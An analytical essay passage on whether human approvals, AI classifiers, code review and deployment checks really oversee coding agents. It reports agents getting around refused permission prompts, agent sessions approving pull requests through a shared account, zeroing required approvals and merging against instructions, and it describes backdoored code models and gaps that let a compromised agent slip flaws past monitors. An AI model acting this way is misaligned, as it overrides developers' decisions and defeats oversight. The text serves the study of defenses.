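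Kodathala and colleagues use "effect" to mean the standard form of a call, which in Wang's terms is much closer to *c* than to E(*c*, σ). If the gateway carries out the call on its own machine, it can resolve symbolic links in file paths, which should help against attacks like SymJack when the tool declares the argument to be a path. But with the commit command, the card would correctly show `git commit -m "wip"` and the hook could still add the notes. The card also would not have shown the hidden copy in the postmark-mcp case, because the package added the copy after receiving the call.

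## Whether the person who approves is judging

The approval card that Kodathala and colleagues designed describes each call accurately, and the language models that read it refused nearly every attack, but a developer who is busy with something else may not read it at all. An approval is informed if the person sees what matters about the action, understands it and could refuse. Seeing means taking the information in, so it isn't enough for a command to be on the screen when somebody presses Enter. Understanding means knowing roughly what will happen if the action goes ahead. A person could refuse if they can say no without serious consequences and if doing so stops what they object to.

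For approval to work as a check on installing the package that retries downloads, the developer has to notice the package's name, notice that it is new to the project, and know that installing it may run a stranger's code on the laptop. The developer also needs time to look for an alternative, and the agent must not install the package some other way after a refusal. If any of these conditions is missing, the installation still goes ahead, because the harness acts on the developer's answer and has no record of the thought behind it.

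### Reading the prompt

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that had damaged, deleted or exposed files, or that had a flaw which could lead to this. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command without its effects. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. A few cases involved both. People tend to publish a report when something has gone badly wrong, so the counts are better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails.

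To give users better information, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent run a command but holds back its changes to files until the user has seen what actually changed. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS can't undo the leak of a password that has left the machine, so it still has to ask before the agent opens sensitive files, and that protection depends on the user reading the question.

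How many people read such questions depends on whom one asks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted to having become less careful over time. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in as requests pile up. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things and the worry wore off. (Colleagues who review agents' pull requests seem to go the same way: *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience.)

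### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

People probably overstate how careful they are. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode.

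The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic gives figures for the cases in which the two disagreed, which are enough to calculate the rest of the comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester working alongside the classifier would therefore have caught only six commands that the classifier missed, and 110 commands, about one in ten, would have got past both.

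Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this fall, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the result, because about five testers in six approved even near the start, before anyone had time to tire of the study.

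The setting probably explains some of that. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, so a destructive command couldn't damage anything of their own. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is sensible. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. My guess is that developers on their own machines catch more than 13.6% of obviously dangerous commands, but we can't tell from the study how many more.

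Anthropic also had a stake in the outcome because it makes the classifier, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default for most individual subscribers. It did not list the commands or say how many harmless ones the classifier blocked in the same sessions, and a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. These limits don't eliminate the gap of 75 percentage points, but they do mean that it applies to commands that look dangerous, the kind the classifier exists to block.

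### Prompts in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that, because if one proposed command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, more than real users do.

The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is written in ordinary language, concerns something the developer has opinions about, and arrives before the agent has done any work that a rejection would waste. People may also reject a plan because they dislike the design, without thinking about danger. Developers' answers to Wu and colleagues would fit this explanation, as 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to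 run a risky or destructive command.

Many permission prompts never appear because users have answered them in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in the terminal had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules cover a language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. It doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so a person has no chance to judge particular actions.

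Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this comparison uses real work, but users chose the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest jobs, the manual sessions would look worse even if users judged actions as well as auto mode did.

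### Knowing what an approval will do

A developer can read a prompt and still not grasp its consequences. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Reading feels safer because it changes nothing, but an agent that has read a file of passwords has them in its context. The two answers conflict when the file contains sensitive data, and a short prompt may not make clear what the file contains.

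People also seem unsure how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what agents do, while nearly half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The gap may arise because people find it easier to admit confusion in an interview than on a tick-box form. Of the survey respondents, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it reported.

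Developers who review code carefully do not reliably review an agent's actions closely before approving them. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. The 61% covers all seven types combined, and the figure for any single type is much lower. Across the whole sample, 21% often approved reading secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often did so for internet access and connected tools. Wu and colleagues also accept that quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar and the risk is low.

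Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to carelessly approve four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to deployment settings. But 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and face more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports from one point in time, so it can't show causation, but it gives little support to the idea that frightening developers will make them read prompts.

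Clearer questions may help more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action, based on a plain-language description, blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

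That is more than four times the testers' 13.6%, though the two experiments differ in almost every respect. Yan's participants answered 18 questions in about ten minutes, so they had little time to tire. The right answer to more than a third of the questions was no, so refusing never became unusual. The questions also concerned everyday matters. Nearly 80% of participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport. The low figure in Anthropic's study is therefore not a fixed limit on human attention. But a coding agent can't easily reproduce these conditions, because almost all its requests are harmless and many are hard to explain in plain words.

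### Whether a refusal is possible

Developers can decline any permission prompt, but declining takes time, which they hoped to save by using an agent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that answering every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, checking that it worked and shipping it. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Nobody would have stopped these people from refusing, but time pressure largely determined their decision.

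Refusing a request may also not stop the agent from pursuing the same end another way. An interviewee who was using Codex turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals but couldn't tell whether it had respected the limits they were meant to set. Agents are meant to try another approach when one is blocked, and users often want this. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A developer who refuses may mean "don't open my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", but has the same button for both. The difference matters a great deal with a compromised tool, which can repeat a refused request in another form.

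Yan also tested rules set in advance, which let people refuse once, before any deadline presses. The rules clearly didn't work as well as their designer might have hoped. Another 35 participants chose "always allow", "never allow" or "ask" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the system asked them about, a higher rate than among people who had written no rules. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions. Yan stopped assigning people to the groups at random partway through recruitment, which weakens the comparison between them.

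### Earlier experiments with insecure suggestions

Before agents could run commands, researchers had studied whether developers notice bad code from an AI tool. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a small code-writing model to suggest insecure code whenever a request contained certain ordinary programming terms. They divided 30 professional developers into three groups of ten. One group had a tool that wrote code from a description, one had a tool that completed code as they typed, and one had no AI tool. Both tools ran on the poisoned model, and the developers didn't know this.

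The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database and find the internet address of a domain name. The table shows how many developers in each group wrote vulnerable code. The share who had taken the vulnerability from the tool is in brackets.

| Part of the task | Tool that writes code | Tool that completes code | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
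| Encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Address lookup | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the code-writing tool mostly skimmed its answer, checked that the program gave the expected output and handed it in. Twelve of the 30 worked in security, and they did no better than the others. Several said they were short of time and concentrated on getting the program to work. A malicious assistant would usually have needed only to produce code that worked to get past these developers.

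The vulnerable queries in the database row may not all be due to poisoning, since nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote one. Oh and colleagues also had no group using a clean version of the tools. Their experiment shows that developers accepted planted flaws, but it can't separate the harm caused by poisoning from the harm of relying on a weak tool.

An ordinary tool can make people less careful too. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 participants an assistant based on an early OpenAI model and had 14 others work without one. Most participants were students. Those with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of five programming tasks. In a database task, 36% of them wrote code that let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7% of the others. Yet on every task they rated their own answers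 as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the difference in security fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Other experiments found a smaller effect or none. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) looks back on a study, also from 2023, in which 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant made critical security mistakes at most 10% more often than the others. The two studies may not disagree much, because the one task on which Perry and colleagues found no clear difference was also in C, a language in which people make many dangerous mistakes without AI. A later experiment, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), found no significant difference in security between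 code from developers who used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no assistant. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code regardless of the assistance they had.

The harm from an assistant that hasn't been tampered with therefore looks modest and may have shrunk as models improved. That is some reassurance about everyday use, but it doesn't address the risk that Oh and colleagues studied, because nobody had tampered with the assistants in the other studies. A better model makes fewer mistakes of its own, but a developer who has learned that its code is usually sound has less reason to look for a flaw that somebody put there deliberately.

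### Software as the approver

If people approve nearly everything, perhaps a program should decide instead. Claude Code now largely works this way, since auto mode is the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the exceptions that still start in manual mode include non-interactive sessions and a configuration that handles health data.

The classifier is a language model whose input is deliberately restricted. Anthropic explained in March that it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files, web pages and command results that the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and planted instructions can't reach it directly. If a web page leads the agent to send passwords to an unknown server, the classifier sees only an attempt to send them, which the user never requested.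 But the restriction also means that when an agent proposes to cancel a job the user didn't name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

Actions pass through a quick check that leans towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the quick one flags. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or several points lower.

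In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it wrongly treated a request to tidy a pull request ("clean up the PR") as permission to run a command that overwrites the shared history. Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully, but the August results suggest that few people do.

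*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested one remedy for such errors. The checking programs were better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones when the user's request stated what the agent was allowed to do. The measured miss rate also depended on how the researchers defined "authorised" and on how much the checker could find out about an action's target, so a figure such as 17% reflects the test as much as the classifier.

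Later tests found lower miss rates. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic had no access to some of the attacks, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples. Because these attacks differed from the 52 cases in March, the drop from 17% to 7% does not measure progress.

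Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average even with permission checks switched off, so there was little left for the classifier to block. The effect of automated review is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

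A classifier still leaves some decisions to the person. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its classifier blocks three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. Yan's experiment suggests that users may then approve actions they didn't request. For one group of participants, a model handled harmless actions and passed on doubtful ones for approval. It correctly passed on all seven unrequested actions, but the participants approved 46% of them.

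The larger gap is that these tests consist of actions that are dangerous in themselves or plainly beyond the request, such as deleting shared work, copying secrets or granting excessive access. Suppose a compromised agent writes the download function and switches off certificate checking. The user asked for the function, so there is no missing consent to detect, and the harm lies in one line of the code. In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier would not examine that line, because edits to files inside the project skip it. Installing a package that the project already lists is normally exempt too, regardless of who listed it. The 1,053 testers did not face anything like this either, because the command in their prompt was meant to look dangerous. Anthropic exempts the edits because version control records them, so somebody can review them later.

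## What a merge adds to a developer's approval

That later review normally takes place in the pull request and ends with a merge, which is an organisation's endorsement of a change. A developer's approval means one person was satisfied. After the merge, the team is responsible for building, shipping and repairing the change. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, distinguish endorsement, the clear acceptance of a particular change, from accountability, the responsibility for the code afterwards. A team can be accountable for code that nobody clearly endorsed, for example when the hosting site automatically merges a pull request because the tests passed.

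The merge may also be the first approval a person gives. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent works unattended, a person no longer approves each step but only the finished result, such as a pull request.

A merge adds a second judgement to the developer's approval only if the reviewer looked at the change and could have rejected it for their own reasons. A reviewer who approves because they trust the developer, the description or the passing tests adds a second approval but no new judgement of the change. The hosting site records both kinds of approval the same way.

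If the developer misses a flaw with probability *p*, and the reviewer then misses it too with probability *q*, the flaw gets through with probability *p* × *q*. If each of them misses half of all flaws and they judge independently, a quarter get through. If the reviewer approves whatever the developer approved, *q* is 1 and half get through, the same as with no review. Malicious assistance raises *q* because the attacker has chosen a flaw that passes the developer's test, and a reviewer who applies the same test will miss it too.

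### What the reviewer has to go on

Suppose a compromised agent has switched off certificate checking in the download function. The agent wrote the function and its test, and probably the pull request's description too. It might describe the change as a download helper with retries that passes its tests, which would be true but would leave out the disabled certificate check. The reviewer can still read the code, but everything that might guide the review comes from the compromised agent.

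People also find it hard to read the lines. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers with experience of agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers had trouble reviewing code that agents had written, and some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

The pull request leaves out the agent's commands, what the agent read and why it chose a dependency. The reviewer sees the name and version of the package that retries downloads, but not whether the agent compared several packages or followed a line in a malicious skill. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a format for recording some of this, including the guidance files that an agent loaded, a fingerprint of each file's contents, and the tools the agent had. With such a record, a reviewer could discover that the agent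 had worked from an altered instruction file. The record would help less against a tampered harness (the software that runs the agent) if the harness also creates the record, as in the paper's example.

A reviewer can make up for some of the missing information with evidence from elsewhere. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) asked two engineers at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, when their reviews had mattered. Both said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as real financial data or extreme values. One had run an agent's test five times and seen it fail three times, although it had passed the automated checks. The other said that review added little when they "read the diff on its own, like a model would". An outside check of the download function could be as simple as pointing it at a server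 with a bad certificate.

### Agents' pull requests in AIDev

Most measurements of how projects treat agents' pull requests are based on AIDev, a public dataset. Its current version, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents in 116,211 GitHub repositories, up to 1 August 2025. It also includes comments, reviews and event histories for 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' marks of interest). The researchers found the pull requests through signs such as a bot's account name or a credit line, so the dataset misses agents' work without such signs.

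The same team's first paper on the dataset, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), compared agents with people in projects with more than 500 stars. Pull requests that were neither merged nor rejected were still open.

| Author | Merged | Rejected | Median hours to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 |
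| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 |

The figures for Cursor and Claude Code are based on fewer than 150 pull requests each, and all of them describe the tools of early 2025. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used a later version of the dataset and counted only closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. Those projects had merged 6,774 of the 11,048 pull requests, or 61%.

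Projects merged half of the accepted Codex pull requests within 18 minutes. This could mean that nobody looked closely, or that the developer had already checked the work and submitted only what was good. Chung and Hassan reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests from AIDev. They found that about 76% of those made with OpenAI's tools went straight from the initial work to a merge, with no recorded review stage, while 90.3% of Copilot's went through review. Part of the difference arises because some projects require a review and others don't.

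People's accounts performed almost all the merges. Automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests, 0.24% of those merged, and a person had reviewed 33 of these first. But GitHub's event history records which account performed a merge, not who decided on it or how carefully anyone reviewed the change.

### Why acceptance rates don't measure detection

AIDev does not label which pull requests were malicious, so the table cannot show how often reviewers detect malicious ones, or whether Copilot's reviewers are the strictest. A malicious pull request that no reviewer caught counts as accepted.

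The overall rate would barely change even if detection changed completely. Let *m* be the share of pull requests that are malicious, *a* the acceptance rate for honest ones and *b* the acceptance rate for malicious ones. The overall acceptance rate is

(1 − *m*)*a* + *mb*.

If one pull request in a thousand is malicious, reviewers who catch every malicious one (*b* = 0) and reviewers who catch none (*b* = 1) differ by 0.1 percentage points in their overall rate. The gaps between the agents in the table are hundreds of times larger, so they must come from something other than how well reviewers catch malicious pull requests.

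The known reasons for rejecting pull requests are mostly mundane. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study that classified rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. Another study it cites found that most rejected pull requests were closed without any comments on specific lines. An experiment with planted flaws, like the one Oh and colleagues ran with individual developers, would be a much better measure of how well reviewers detect flaws.

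### How closely people look

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of the 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had received no review, and that AI tools alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, their counts work out to similar rates of human involvement, 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for people's.

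The content of people's comments differed more. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% of their comments on people's pull requests. Such instructions can improve the code without anybody judging the whole change. Duma and colleagues also seem to have counted only general discussion, because their total of 39,122 comments is exactly the number of discussion comments in AIDev, which stores formal verdicts and comments on particular lines separately. If so, a pull request that a reviewer approved without commenting would count as unreviewed.

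In more recent data, a larger share of agents' merged pull requests gets human review, but each review may be getting thinner. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and found that the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for people's pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate*, cited in the discussion of permission prompts for reviewers' rising approval rate, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work in 2025. As they gained experience, their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. They may have had good reason to relax if the agents' code had improved, but the study couldn't measure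 whether it had.

These results are compatible because one concerns whether anybody reviews a change and the other concerns how much attention the reviewer gives it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found signs of thinner review in open-source AI projects up to the middle of 2026, where people wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines. But the gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other pull requests disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that reviewers put more effort into AI-generated code, going through 11.8% more rounds of discussion than on code written by people. I am more confident that human review has become more common than I am in any claim about its quality.

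Even the first trend depends on whether the developer who invoked an agent counts as an independent reviewer of its work. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if that developer counts, and less otherwise. In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, that developer was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the corresponding figure for people's was 21.5%.

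### Whose name is on the change

Separation of duties means that the person who makes a change should not be the only one who approves it. Hosting sites enforce this by comparing accounts, so the check depends on which account an agent uses. *The Rise of AI Teammates* found in 2025 that Devin, Copilot and Cursor identified themselves in their commits, while commits made with Codex and Claude Code carried the developer's name, with an added credit line only for Claude Code. Labeling of agents' work also varies within a team. Manji linked 657 of Bashi AI's merged pull requests to agents, but only 229 carried an explicit mark.

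If an agent works through the developer's account, the site treats the developer as the author, and a rule that requires somebody else's approval sends the change to a colleague. If the agent has its own account, the site treats the developer who requested the change as somebody else, so that developer could approve it. The developer may review the agent's work carefully, but the compromised tool was responding to that same developer's request, so the approval can't also count as a second person's judgement.

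GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the number a project requires, and that another reviewer must approve it. The rule applies only to Copilot, so a team that gives another company's agent its own account needs to make sure the requester's approval doesn't count there either. GitHub also has an option to require approval from someone other than whoever pushed the latest commit, but this wouldn't exclude the requester if the agent pushed it.

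Manji cites a stricter standard from a draft of SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain. It requires two trusted persons to agree to any change to protected code. A developer and an agent don't meet it, regardless of how many accounts they use. Many projects would also struggle to meet it. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which examined 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 projects, found that spreading review among several people was relatively uncommon, though larger projects did it more.

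### Approvals that an agent submitted

At Bashi AI, where Manji was technical lead, a rule could work as written and still leave the second judgement in doubt. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through a single GitHub account. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a business protects its customers' data, and its evidence was that someone other than the author approved every change.

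Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into its main code, not counting automatic dependency updates. Every one had an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing test on the exact version merged. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried marks of an agent on the engineer's side. GitHub showed two people for each of these 57, although an agent had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval.

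Manji had decided on some of the 71 changes and let a session pass the decision on, and had left others to sessions with instructions to review critically. Manji kept no record of which changes were handled which way, and GitHub has nowhere to put one. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

GitHub did handle binding well. It ties an approval to a particular commit, and on branches with the right protection it cancels the approval if somebody changes the code afterwards. It cancelled 106 of the team's approvals for this reason between 28 September and 16 October. Binding can't preserve a reviewer's reservations, though. One engineer approved two changes on condition that the team also fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account before anybody had fixed the figure.

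The shared account could also change the approval rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Manji found several such changes in the transcripts, all made by agent sessions. Written instructions were a weak safeguard. In August, a session merged two pull requests even though Manji had told it only to do research and report back.

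Manji now recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from named people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The team hadn't yet tested these measures. This is also one small company's report on itself over a short period, and Manji manages the two engineers who answered the questions. Still, the weakness doesn't depend on the company's size, because any site that identifies people by their accounts will record an agent's approval as its owner's if the agent uses the owner's account.

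### AI reviewers

Some teams now openly count an AI reviewer's approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's approvals could count towards the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The 1 September announcement made no exception for changes that Copilot had written.

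An AI reviewer can read every line every time, which is a clear advantage over a human reviewer. One of Manji's engineers admitted to usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line", and already left much of the close reading to review agents. A disabled certificate check is a familiar flaw that takes a line or two, and a good AI reviewer may well notice it when a hurried colleague doesn't.

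Studies of AI reviewers in real projects mostly measure whether developers find the comments useful. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed, and that 12 of 13 AI reviewers produced a lot of low-value feedback. People may not have reviewed pull requests that nobody wanted, which would explain part of the gap. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 300 projects, found that developers adopted suggestions from people more often than those from AI tools. These studies don't measure how many planted flaws a current model would catch.

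The harder problem is that an AI reviewer may not be independent of the AI that wrote the code. In the first AIDev paper, Copilot's own reviewer wrote 91% of the automated reviews on Copilot's pull requests. An author and a reviewer that run on the same model may share its blind spots, including any that an attacker has trained into it. Using another company's model would deal with that, but the two tools could still share a source of error. For example, a reviewer that loads the same altered instruction file as the author may conclude that insecure code follows the team's rules. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that a misleading description can also sway a reviewer built on any model. In Roesner and Kohno's SICA experiments, the AI reviewers, like the agent, favored a better benchmark score.

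*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that crafted input can also mislead an AI agent into accepting a change without reviewing its code.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can now meet every goal of code review, faster and on a larger scale than people can. It would still have people handle decisions about a system's overall design, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The argument is reasonable for honest mistakes, because even a reviewer who shares the author's blind spots catches many of them. It is weaker when the tool is compromised, because an attacker can look for flaws that both author and reviewer miss.

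Anthropic's Claude Code team already divides the work along similar lines. According to Willison, who published a transcript of a conversation with the team, people still review critical changes by hand, while AI increasingly reviews the "outer layers" of the product. An attacker who knows how a team divides its reviews can target the parts left to AI. A small helper that downloads a file would probably be one of those parts, even though it connects to whatever address a user pastes in.

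## What a deployment pipeline checks, and what it does not

Once a team has merged the download function, perhaps nobody will read it again. The pipeline still checks it several times before it reaches users, and most of these checks work well. But each check shows only one specific thing, and people can easily take a row of green ticks to mean that the software is safe.

The table lists five common checks and the claim that passing each one establishes. The last column gives a harmful change that a compromised agent could make while writing the download function without making that claim false.

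| Check | What a pass establishes | A harmful change that leaves it true |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code gave the expected results for the inputs in the tests | The function stops checking certificates |
| Scanner | The scanner recognised nothing harmful in the files it examined | When a download fails, the function retries from a backup server that an outsider controls |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed this exact artifact, and nobody has altered it since | The artifact contained a flaw before the pipeline signed it |
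| Provenance | A particular build system made the artifact from a particular version of the source code | That version of the source code contains the flaw |
| Deployment approval | Somebody entitled to approve accepted the object named in the approval | Another file, which the approved one refers to, gives the application a new permission |

### Tests and scanners

The download function passes its test even though certificate checking is switched off. A test that checks that the function rejects an invalid certificate would expose the flaw, but somebody has to think of writing it, and here the compromised agent wrote the tests.

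Scanners don't depend on the agent in this way. Some look for known malicious code and others for known kinds of mistake, such as a disabled certificate check. An automated scan of agents' pull requests has already found a few disabled checks. The backup server is harder to catch because plenty of legitimate software retries a failed download from a second address, and a scanner usually can't tell who runs the server or whether the team wanted it.

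A scan also has to finish before the release to keep malware from reaching users. On npm, maintainers can stage a package, which means uploading it for approval before users can get it. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a maintainer can now approve a staged package only after the malware scan is complete. A malicious package can still pass if the scanner doesn't recognise the malware.

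### What provenance establishes

GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) explains that when a team verifies an artifact's signature before deployment, it knows it is deploying exactly what it built. Provenance, a verifiable record of where software came from and how a build system produced it, also links the artifact to one run of the pipeline.

The current version of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), 1.2, has two tracks. The Build Track concerns build integrity, which means that the build uses the correct, unmodified source and dependencies and follows the producer's instructions, and that nobody changes the artifact between stages. The Source Track, new in this version, concerns source integrity, which means that the source represents what its producer intended, goes through the expected processes, and stays unmodified after the producer accepts it.

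A valid record isn't enough, because an attacker can get one for a build of the attacker's own repository, so the user has to compare the record with expected values. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, for version 1.0, describes a verifier that compares a package's record with the repository, branch, build instructions and build system set in advance for that package, and rejects the package if they differ. Until early 2025, GitHub's verification command succeeded if the artifact had any signed statement attached, even just a list of components.

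### Why a faithful build keeps the flaw

Let *s* be the version of the source code that the team merged, *b* the build process and *x* the artifact. Build provenance supports the statement

*x* = *b*(*s*).

If a line in *s* turns off certificate checking, a faithful build has to carry that line into *x*, and a rebuild from the same source reproduces it. Signatures, build provenance and rebuilds all compare a later stage with an earlier one, and the earliest stage is source code that the team has already accepted.

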